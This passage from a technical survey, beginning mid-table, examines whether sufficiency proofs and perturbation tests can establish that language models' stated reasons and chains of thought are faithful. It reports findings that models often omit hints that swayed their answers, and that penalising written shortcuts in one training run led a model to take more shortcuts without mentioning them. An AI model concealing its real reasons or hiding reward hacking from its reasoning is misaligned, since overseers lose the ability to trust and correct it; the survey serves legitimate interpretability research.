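| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 1B | 89% | 84% | 96% |
| | Llama 3B | 83% | 78% | 97% |
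| | Qwen 4B | 92% | 84% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 1B | 35% | 26% | 90% |
| | Llama 3B | 51% | 28% | 92% |
| | Qwen 4B | 39% | 24% | 92% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| | Llama 3B | 62% | 95% | 93% |
| | Qwen 4B | 91% | 92% | 85% |

Accuracy on full passages stayed within three percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, which contains no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning never taught the models to abstain. On TriviaQA, Merlin-Arthur training was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and for Qwen it was worse.

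Deiseroth and colleagues also report an "explained information fraction", the guaranteed information as a share of the information the model's predictions carry. After Merlin-Arthur training it was between 0.29 and 0.62. Not all of the reported figures follow from the published formula, so they warrant caution. For Llama 1B on TriviaQA, ordinary and Merlin-Arthur training have the same rounded completeness (99%) and soundness (91%), so the formula gives about 0.55 for both, but the reported values are 0.03 for ordinary training and 0.29 for Merlin-Arthur training.

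Even with exact figures, the guarantee would apply to an average over a distribution of questions. An average precision of 80% could mean perfect evidence for four in five questions and worthless evidence for the rest, and the bound doesn't identify which questions have worthless evidence. A worst-case proof covers one prompt and every allowed change to it, but implies nothing about other prompts. The average may be enough for choosing between two systems, but someone who disputes a particular answer needs the worst-case proof.

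### Sound bounds on what a model can write

Verifiers of generated text could supply part of such a proof. Suppose BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, stops its search for one prompt when finished responses with the required property account for 70% of the probability and finished responses without it account for 5%. The other 25% is unexplored, so the probability that a response has the property is between 70% and 95%. This proves that the probability reaches a level τ of 60%, but leaves open whether it reaches 90%.

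Proving sufficiency would require one such run for every allowed prompt. With responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, working on 32 at once, for an average of about five seconds per prompt. If seven words can each be visible or masked, there are 128 prompts, which would take about 11 minutes at that rate. With 20 such words, there are about a million prompts, which would take two months.

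Many of those prompts might also remain undecided. In a test of whether a 4-billion-parameter model writes secure code, BEAVER could not decide 143 of 300 prompts at a level of 90%. One undecided prompt is enough to block a proof of sufficiency. Short factual answers should be easier to decide, because the computation needed grows with the length of the response and with how widely the model spreads its probability.

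*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMCHECKER, a tool that follows only the most probable tokens at each step, for example until they cover 90% of the probability. It then computes exact results for this reduced tree of possible outputs. But after ten tokens, the tree may cover only 35% of the original probability (0.9¹⁰). To get a sound bound for the full model, one has to treat the remaining 65% as unknown.

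*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare harmful responses by steering the model's internal state towards them, then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to those it finds. The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, however poor the steering is, because any missed response could only increase it. The same approach could search for responses that lack the required property. If their total probability exceeds 1 − τ for some allowed prompt, the held words are not sufficient. The approach cannot prove that the held words are sufficient, because finding few such responses doesn't rule out others.

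## What can a sufficient subset prove about a model's stated reasons?

Chatbots often explain their answers in words, either afterwards or in a chain of thought written before the answer. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call it dangerous to confuse the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. For example, a judge might rely on a convincing account of why a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend, even though the prediction was based on something else.

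People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it unless they already know how the model works, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make users more successful doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

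*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) points out that there is also no record of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation suggests. A proof of sufficiency covers every allowed change at once.

### From a sentence to parts of the prompt

Suppose a prompt reads: "A vase is broken. There are paw prints on the table. There is fur on the shards. A vet who read this question says the answer is B. Who broke the vase: (A) the child or (B) the cat?" The model answers B and explains that the paw prints (e1) and the fur (e2) point to the cat. It doesn't mention the hint, which is the vet's opinion (h). A testable version of its explanation is that e1 and e2 are a sufficient subset, meaning that the answer stays B however h is changed.

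This version leaves out how the evidence is supposed to support the answer. A model that picks the cat whenever it sees the word "fur", without connecting fur to cats, could pass the same test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly notes that a sentence describing a model's internal state can contain enough information to recover that state and still include a false claim about it.

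Many explanations also use words that are not in the prompt. If the model had added that cats often knock things over, no part of the prompt could be held fixed to test that reason. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues tried to turn explanations back into inputs automatically. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, many explanations fit templates such as "X is the same as Y", where X and Y give a new pair of sentences. But the method worked for only 39% to 45% of explanations on that dataset, and the researchers could not build a version for a dataset of commonsense questions.

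Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, measure how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two. This avoids interpreting the explanation's text, so it works for any wording, but it tests what prompted the explanation rather than what the explanation says. For example, the vet's hint might lead the model to write an explanation about fur that never mentions the hint.

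### Three tests

Once we know which parts of the prompt the model cites, we can ask three things:

1. Are the cited parts sufficient?
2. Does some sufficient subset avoid the uncited cue?
3. Is the uncited cue in every sufficient subset?

For the first test, a verifier holds the cited parts fixed and lets everything else vary. The other two tests share a single query, which La Malfa and colleagues used to detect bias. In this query, the verifier lets only the cue vary. If the answer can change, the cue is in every sufficient subset; otherwise, some sufficient subset avoids it.

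If the verifier runs out of time, the second and third tests remain undecided. If the cited parts pass the first test, the second query is unnecessary, because the cited parts are already a sufficient subset that excludes the cue.

Earlier researchers used sampled versions of these tests. Atanasova and colleagues checked whether an input built from the stated reasons gets the same prediction, which resembles the first test. They also inserted words that changed the prediction and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one case, adding "blue" before "suit" in "a tall person in a suit" changed the prediction, but the explanation said only that a man is not a tall person. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions an inserted word if and only if that word changed the decision.

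### Three toy models

Suppose that each of the three sentences about prints, fur and the vet can either stay or disappear, while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. There are then only eight prompts, so eight runs settle all three tests for any model that always gives the same prompt the same answer. The model has answered B with all three sentences present and has cited the prints and the fur. Here are three rules it might be following:

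| Model | Answers B when | Subset-minimal sufficient subsets | Are the prints and fur sufficient? | Is the hint in every sufficient subset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either-route | the hint is present, or both the prints and the fur are | {h}, {e1, e2} | yes | no |
| joint | the hint and the prints are both present | {h, e1} | no | yes |
| hint-only | the hint is present | {h} | no | yes |

The hint-only model's explanation fails, as it should. Deleting the hint changes the answer, so the prints and the fur did not guarantee it.

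The joint model gets the same two verdicts, but its explanation is partly right, since its answer depends on the prints. We can tell the two models apart by deleting only the prints, which changes the joint model's answer but not the hint-only model's. For both models, the tests prove that the answer depends on a hint that the explanation leaves out.

The either-route model passes because the prints and the fur guarantee B without the hint, but the hint also guarantees B without them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes are present and either would have been enough. The tests cannot show whether the model followed the evidence, the hint or both.

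A model could also pass the first test by citing the whole prompt, which is always sufficient. Requiring the cited parts to be subset-minimal would prevent this but could penalise an honest answer. If the either-route model cited the prints, the fur and the hint, the citation would fail this requirement, even though it might be the most accurate account of what the model used.

### Why a pass proves less than a failure

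A sufficiency test can refute the claim that a stated reason is complete, but it cannot confirm that the model used the reason. This is an inference from the definition of sufficiency, and nobody appears to have published such tests with proofs. Parcalabescu and Frank make a similar argument about existing tests, which are weaker. They argue that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

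Jacovi and Goldberg discuss the common assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. They find this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof might require checking every possible input. A verifier removes that practical obstacle because it can cover all allowed inputs. However, the either-route model passes even when all eight prompts are checked, so a missed case can't be the reason it passes.

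A failure also may not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may instead be incomplete. A transformer spreads its computation over many parts, and a short text has to leave most of it out. By this argument, the joint model's mention of the prints is true, but its explanation is incomplete because it omits the hint.

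Whether the omission matters depends on what the explanation claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of US lenders, who must list the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. Such a list need not contain everything that guaranteed the refusal, so it could fail the sufficiency test and still be accurate. An explanation that the model relied only on the evidence makes a stronger claim, which the same test can refute.

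"Because" is also ambiguous about which question it answers. Marques-Silva describes sufficient subsets as answers to "Why?" and contrastive sets as answers to "Why not?". In the either-route model, the prints and the fur together are an answer to "Why B?" but not to "Why not A?", since the model still answers B when both are removed. Changing the answer requires removing the hint and either the prints or the fur.

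Common scores for explanations disagree for the same reason. The sufficiency score measures whether the selected words alone preserve the prediction, and the comprehensiveness score measures whether removing them weakens it. For the either-route model, citing the prints and the fur gets the best possible sufficiency score and the worst possible comprehensiveness score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

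### Many subsets and many possible replacements

A prompt can have many sufficient subsets, so finding one that differs from the stated reason proves little. For example, if a search returns {h} for the either-route model, that doesn't show that the cited evidence was irrelevant. The first and third tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on which subset a search finds. The first checks the cited parts directly, and the third covers every sufficient subset with one query.

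The results depend on the replacement set. Suppose a model reasons correctly from the prints and the fur when there is no hint, but follows any hint it gets. If the vet's sentence can only be deleted, the answer stays B, and the evidence is sufficient. If the sentence can also become "A vet who read this question says the answer is A", the answer changes, and the hint is in every sufficient subset. Both results are correct, because the model would have answered B without the hint, but a different hint would have overruled the evidence.

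Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of comparisons needs a justification that fits the setting, such as the purpose of the explanation or the rules that govern it. An auditor can delete the hint to find out whether it changed this answer, but should include hints for other answers among the comparisons to find out whether hints can override evidence.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that tests of this kind suit large language models. Models can react to a missing comma, and they may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is removed. If a proof allows commas to vary, every sufficient subset would have to include a comma that the model is sensitive to. A model that gives the same answer whatever remains has the opposite problem, because the empty set is sufficient and every citation passes.

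Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest that an explanation is unfaithful if the prediction stays the same after the cited words are masked. That rule is too strict when more than one reason is enough to produce the prediction. Even if the either-route model did follow the prints and the fur, it would still answer B after they were masked, because the hint would be enough. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) allows for this. It makes a model forget a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. It treats the resulting score as a lower bound, because another line of reasoning may preserve the answer even when the forgotten step was faithful.

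### Same answers, different mechanisms

Two programs could implement the either-route rule differently. One checks for the hint first, answers B if it finds one, and reads the evidence only if there is no hint. The other checks the prints and the fur first and reads the hint only if either is missing. On the original prompt, the explanation "because of the prints and the fur" is false for the first program and true for the second. Both give the same answer to all eight prompts, so no test based only on answers can distinguish them.

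Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations instead assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list this as a working assumption of the field and leave others to judge whether it is valid, but the two programs are a counterexample.

Unlike both programs, a transformer doesn't stop when it finds an answer. All its attention heads run on every prompt, and their outputs add up. A transformer could implement the either-route rule by adding 3 points to the score for B if the prompt contains the hint and 2 points if it contains both pieces of evidence, then answering B if the total is at least 1. With everything present, the total is 5, of which the hint contributes 3. Both routes contribute to the answer, so citing only the evidence is accurate but omits the larger contribution, and the sufficiency test does not detect the omission. Cases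 like this support Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The gap is wider for explanations that a model writes after its answer, because a separate computation produces them. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks whether that computation uses the cue that caused the answer. If the explanation doesn't mention the cue, the text alone doesn't show whether the computation used it.

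Examining a model's internal states does not always show whether its stated reasons are the real ones. Eftekharizadeh stresses that information can be present in a network without having any effect, and that changing an internal state can affect the output for reasons unrelated to that information. In one experiment, moving a model's internal state along a direction that encoded the cue had a large effect. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so much of the effect did not depend on which cue the model had seen.

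Eftekharizadeh therefore counts a positive result as evidence that the model uses the cue only if the result beats such a control. A negative result means only "not established", because the model might use the cue through some other part.

### When the reasons come before the answer

A chain of thought can be part of the mechanism that produces the answer, because the model reads it before answering. It also changes when the prompt does, so a test must either keep the original chain fixed or let the model write a new one for each altered prompt.

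As with other generated text, if the text containing the model's stated reasons is held fixed, no word of the prompt may be needed for sufficiency, even if the hint shaped every line of that text. If the model writes a new text for each altered prompt, the test captures all of the hint's influence, including its influence through the text. But each new text states its own reasons, and the test applies only to those in the original.

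Zaman and Srivastava separate the two kinds of influence with mediation analysis, a method from statistics. Let x be the prompt without the hint and x_h the prompt with it, and let c and c_h be the chains of thought the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 0.2 with neither the hint nor the text it led to, 0.3 when we add only the hint, and 0.8 when we add only the text. The direct effect is 0.1 and the indirect effect is 0.6, so the hint acts mainly through the text. The text can have this effect without ever mentioning the hint, for example by dwelling on the evidence for B and skipping the evidence for A. Such a text helped produce the answer but omits the reason the model wrote it that way.

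*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought sufficient if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer, and necessary if altering it changes the answer. It stresses that a chain of thought can be sufficient without being necessary, because the model may take a shortcut straight from the prompt to the answer. This kind of sufficiency is much weaker than a proof that the chain of thought fixes the answer under every allowed change to the prompt. Even such a proof would not rule out the shortcut, because on an easy question the chain of thought and the prompt might each be enough to determine the answer.

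### From words to parts of the network

To find out which route a model takes, researchers look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for some behaviour. The usual test switches off the rest of the network, or replaces its activity with fixed values, and checks that the output stays about the same on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with proofs. They define two guarantees:

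- Input robustness: with fixed values outside the circuit, its output stays within a set distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region.
- Patching robustness: on given inputs, the circuit's output stays within that distance when the parts outside it take any values that inputs in the region can produce.

Patching robustness more closely resembles a sufficient subset, with parts of the network in place of words. To check either guarantee, the method combines a copy of the circuit and the full network, side by side, into one larger network. A standard verifier, α,β-CROWN, then bounds the difference between their outputs. The method searches for the circuit by applying the deletion algorithm to the network's components.

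Hadad and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using individual neurons as components for MNIST and convolutional filters for the rest. TaxiNet contains camera images from a taxiing aircraft. The table compares circuits chosen from samples with circuits proved robust to changes in the input:

| Images | Components, sampled | Sampled circuits that were robust | Components, proved | Seconds to find a proved circuit |
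|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but they took minutes to find, while sampling took less than a second.

Deletion can stop too early here, because adding components to a circuit can break it. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, in which the network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. One part outputs x₂ and two others output x₁. Together these three compute x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so deletion stops there, even though removing both copies of x₁ would leave a part that computes x₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that deletion gives a subset-minimal circuit if it checks both guarantees together,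 the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of possible internal values counts as possible.

The same network contains another circuit for x₂, which combines a part that outputs x₁ with one that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ. This circuit shares no component with the single part that outputs x₂, yet both match the full network on every input. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that work of this kind certifies how a circuit behaves but does not identify a unique true circuit. For the vase question, a proof might show that a circuit that reads only the prints and the fur is enough for answer B, but other parts of the network that read the hint might also be enough.

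Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, found this kind of redundancy in a language model choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani could verify the circuit directly on all 128 possible inputs in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, but this was intractable in a model the size of GPT-2 small. For the larger model, Somani instead removed the normalisation layers, replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs and adjusted how their outputs fed into the rest of the model. The resulting circuit has three connections, and a solver proved that it chooses the right mark on all 1,280 listed prompts. The proof applies only to the rebuilt circuit on those prompts, not to the original model's mechanism.

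Every connection is necessary within the verified circuit, where cutting any one of them changes the answer on 640 prompts. But before replacing two attention heads with programs, Somani switched both heads off, and the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it already had another way to reach the right answer on nearly all of them.

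## What have tests of stated reasons found?

Early tests planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added phrases such as "I think the answer is (A)" and found that chains of thought often left the phrase out even when it had swayed the answer. That year, Lanham and colleagues edited chains of thought or cut them short, and found that some models and tasks depended on the written reasoning far more than others. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that these models often mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. Training can make this worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training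 run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Other tests alter the words, documents or reasoning steps that a model gives as the basis for its answer, and check whether the answer changes. Each test covers only a sample of the possible changes, so none proves that the stated basis is sufficient for the answer.

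### Cited words

If a model correctly names the words that decided its answer, it should be unable to give that answer once those words are removed. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested this on five models from the Llama2, Falcon and Mistral families. The tasks were judging film reviews, answering two kinds of questions about short passages, and deciding whether one text follows from another. The model listed the words it needed, a program blanked them out, and the model then tried to classify the remaining text in a new session, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. In a second version, the model blanked out the words itself, and in a third, it edited the text to get a different answer.

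No type of explanation was faithful across all models and tasks. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations came from editing the text for Llama2, listing words for Mistral, and blanking out words for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama2 model's word lists were faithful on only two of the four datasets.

A pass shows that every sufficient subset contains at least one of the cited words, if the blanked-out text is an allowed replacement. It does not show that the cited words are sufficient, which would require a proof over all allowed replacements rather than a test on one altered text. Siegel, Heess and colleagues point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) that the test also sets no limit on the number of cited words, so a model could pass by citing the whole text. Madsen and colleagues recognised this possibility but did not observe it.

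In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) limited most explanations to one word and tried to train models to choose that word better. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2. The models classified the sentiment of tweets and the topic of news headlines, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. To create training examples, the researchers blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's own label fell. They then trained the model to give the word that caused the largest drop as its explanation.

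They trained on 50,000 such examples for each task and style, then tested on up to 5,000 new texts. The table gives the share of explanations for tweets that passed, meaning that the corresponding edit changed the label:

| Explanation style | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name the most important word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| blank out that word | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
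| change one word to reverse the label | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. The gains also carried over to styles not used in training. On tweets, the 13B model trained only to name the most important word also became better at blanking it out and at reversing the label. The gains carried over less well to other tasks. Training on tweets raised the naming score by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news, while the other two styles transferred poorly.

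The highest possible score was not much higher than 30%. On 1,000 tweets, blanking out the word with the largest measured effect changed the 7B model's label in 34% of cases. With two labels, if blanking out some single word changes the label, blanking out this one does too. So for about two thirds of the tweets, no one-word explanation of this style could have passed. In those tweets, several words may support the label without any one of them being necessary. As before, the test sampled one edit per explanation, so it proved nothing about other edits.

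### Cited documents

A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the document also influenced the model to write it. If a model produces the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany from its training and then looks for a document that supports it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

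Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real user questions from the Natural Questions collection, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to another document without supporting context, and ran the model again.

When the answer still contained the phrase, the model cited the planted copy in 12% of cases if it was in a random document, 57% if it was in a relevant but previously uncited document, and 55% if it was in a document the model had already cited for something else. The 57% applies only to these planted copies and does not mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

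The test also does not show whether the planted phrase influenced the answer, since the phrase was in the prompt when the model wrote. Removing the planted document and checking whether the model still made the statement would test this more directly. The researchers tried one planted document at a time on a sample of questions, so their result is evidence that the model matches phrases when it cites, but does not prove that it did so for any particular citation.

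### Minimal cores of reasoning traces

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, apply sufficiency to the steps of a model's written reasoning. Let x be the question, z the full list of T steps, and z_S the steps that remain, in their original order. The question itself always stays visible. They define two kinds of sufficiency:

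- Answer-preserving: the model's most probable answer given x and z_S is the same as its most probable answer given x and z.
- Distribution-preserving: D(p(· | x, z_S), p(· | x, z)) ≤ ε, where p gives the probabilities of the candidate answers and D is a measure of distance, here KL divergence.

Suppose deleting a step lowers the probability of the leading answer from 0.99 to 0.6, and there is only one other candidate. The answer stays the same, but the KL divergence is about 1.2, far above the tolerances of 0.05 and 0.10 used in the experiments. Chowdhury and Manocha call the second criterion stricter, although it doesn't always guarantee the same answer. A KL divergence of 0.10 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.22, so the leading answer is certain to stay ahead only if it originally led by more than about 0.45.

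A minimal core is a smallest sufficient subset of the steps. The researchers search for one by greedy deletion, which avoids checking all 2ᵀ subsets of T steps. In each round, the program tries removing each remaining step separately. Among the removals that preserve sufficiency, it makes the one with the least estimated harm, measured, for example, by the drop in the probability of the original answer. It stops when no single removal preserves sufficiency. For ten steps, this takes at most 55 checks.

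Greedy deletion may not find a true minimal core, because it removes only one step at a time. Suppose one step mistakenly adds 1 to a total and a later step subtracts it. Removing either step alone gives a wrong answer, but removing both does not, so greedy deletion would keep both.

The experiments covered three open-weight models and GPT-5 on six benchmarks. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, MATH500, AIME24 and AMC23 contain harder mathematics, GPQA-Diamond tests expert science, and StrategyQA requires combining everyday facts. The table gives the average number of steps before and after deletion for the smallest open model and GPT-5, and the share of answers that stayed the same:

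| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: steps | Same answer | GPT-5: steps | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.9 → 4.4 | 90% | 9.8 → 3.8 | 96% |
| MATH500 | 12.3 → 7.3 | 84% | 13.7 → 6.5 | 90% |
| AIME24 | 10.2 → 6.7 | 77% | 11.4 → 6.0 | 85% |
| AMC23 | 9.8 → 6.0 | 81% | 10.9 → 5.2 | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.8 → 5.0 | 76% | 8.7 → 4.4 | 84% |
| StrategyQA | 7.4 → 3.7 | 88% | 8.1 → 3.2 | 95% |

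Across all models and benchmarks, the average trace shrank from 9.9 steps to 5.3, a reduction of 46%. The distribution-preserving criterion allowed less deletion, removing 39% of steps with a tolerance of 0.10 and 34% with 0.05. A smaller share of steps was removable on harder problems (34%) than on easy ones (58%).

The cores kept the original answer in 86% of cases on average. The figure should be 100%, because the algorithm accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same. The paper does not explain the difference. Random variation between runs could be responsible, in which case some deletions were accepted by chance. The search also does not prove that the cores that kept the answer are minimal, because it follows a single path of deletions and samples the model's answers along it.

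The cores in the published examples may also contain steps that a model does not need to reach the answer. One problem gives a + b = 10 and ab = 21 and asks for a² + b². Deletion removed an introductory remark, a second method and a check, leaving a core of three steps: the formula for (a + b)², the substitution, and the conclusion that the answer is 58. But a model could presumably copy 58 from the last step without the other two. A simpler problem asks for 2x if x + 5 = 12. Its core contains two steps, though a capable model could probably answer without any written steps.

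Copying may also partly explain how well cores work for other models. A core from one model led another to the expected answer in 85% of cases, compared with 88% for full traces and 64% for random subsets of the same length. Removing every statement of the final answer would show how much of this success came from the reasoning.

### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ask a simpler question about each step. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, splitting the written reasoning into sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer when shown alone. The model sees the original question in both tests. Some of the results were:

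| Model | Film reviews: necessary | Film reviews: sufficient alone | GSM8K: necessary | GSM8K: sufficient alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if it neither improves accuracy much nor contains many necessary steps. They call it scaffolding if it improves accuracy but individual steps rarely matter. They conclude that most models produce these two kinds of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 depend on their steps.

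The o4-mini figures are doubtful as measurements of reasoning. The film review task has two labels, so random guessing would recover the original label about half the time, but o4-mini did so in 1.6% of cases, even though it could still read the review. Many of its replies probably contained no readable label, which the test would count as a changed answer. Kimi-K2.5 similarly scored 0% on the same task without written reasoning, even with strict formatting instructions. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that it cannot answer without reasoning, but a model that could only guess should still score near 50%.

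The researchers had already found one error of this type, in the program that reads answers on a news task. Correcting it changed Claude Opus's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%. Their conclusion about reinforcement learning also fits poorly with a study they cite by Han and colleagues, which found that a standard form of this training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points.

Low necessity doesn't prove that reasoning is decorative. If a model has two independent routes to an answer, necessity can be zero, because whichever step is removed, the other route still leads to the answer. Basu and Chakraborty argue that if a model had k independent routes, removing one step could disrupt at most 1/k of them. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes, and they consider that absurd. However, their formula gives an upper limit on k, not a lower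 one. The test deletes sentences one at a time from a sample of replies, so it cannot rule out a second route or prove that the whole chain is unnecessary.

### Replacing a step

Deleting a reasoning step tests whether the model needs it, while replacing the step with a false one tests whether the model follows what it wrote. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used replacement on lookup puzzles made of invented words, in which the model follows a chain of two to six facts and writes down each intermediate result. For every step, the researchers prepared a false result and worked out the final answer that should follow from it.

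They inserted the false result in two ways. In the first, they edited the text and let the model continue. In the second, called activation patching, they left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal state at that step with the state from a run in which it had written the false result. A step passed if the answer changed to the predicted one, so an unrelated disruption did not count.

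With Qwen3-4B, editing the text succeeded in 88.2% of cases, patching in 76.9%, and patching a random position in 11.3%. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching succeeded in 54.8% of cases overall, and its success rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the original reasoning, since the model may simply reread the altered text.

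That is plausible, but part of the gap may exist because patching is a weaker intervention. Editing the text changes the input to every layer, while patching at the eighth layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Patching a fact in the prompt, which served as a rough upper limit, succeeded in only 83% of cases. Both methods sampled one false value per step, so neither gives a proof that covers the other values.

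In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a chain sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To estimate whether a step is necessary, they replace it and let the model rewrite everything after it several times. They then have a model judge whether the new chains are sound, and drop the original step if most are. Because this estimate relies on samples, it doesn't prove that the remaining steps are necessary.

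On GSM8K, one version of the method cut Qwen's reasoning from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. On AIME, the same version only cut it from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Higher accuracy helps if the aim is to write better reasoning, but an explanation has to account for the answer the model gave, even a wrong one. The method's definition, however, counts a chain that fully determines a wrong answer as insufficient.

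### Do the definitions explain the conflicts?

The four studies of reasoning steps use similar words for different tests:

| Study | Change to the reasoning | Later steps | Outcome of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and Manocha | delete several steps | kept | original answer stays |
| Basu and Chakraborty | delete one step | kept | original answer changes |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | insert a false result | model writes new ones | predicted wrong answer appears |
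| Yu and colleagues | replace one step | model writes new ones | chain no longer sound |

These differences explain several apparent contradictions. For most general-purpose models, Basu and Chakraborty find that few single steps are necessary, whereas cores retain about half. Both can be true because a calculation may appear twice. Either copy can then be removed, so neither is necessary, but a core may have to keep one.

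Deletion and replacement can also give opposite results for the same model. In a lookup puzzle, the model can find a deleted intermediate result again in the prompt, so its answer may not change. If the result is replaced with a false one, the model may use it. As with retrieved passages, what counts as sufficient depends on whether false replacements are allowed.

The results of Yu and colleagues' method depend heavily on how hard the problem is for the model that writes the continuations. Few steps seem necessary on easy arithmetic, because that model can reach the answer by another path from almost anywhere. On AIME, where the initial accuracy was 17%, nearly every step seems necessary, because most continuations probably fail whichever step is missing. Chowdhury and Manocha keep the later steps, which may already contain the result, and remove 34% to 47% of the steps on AIME24.

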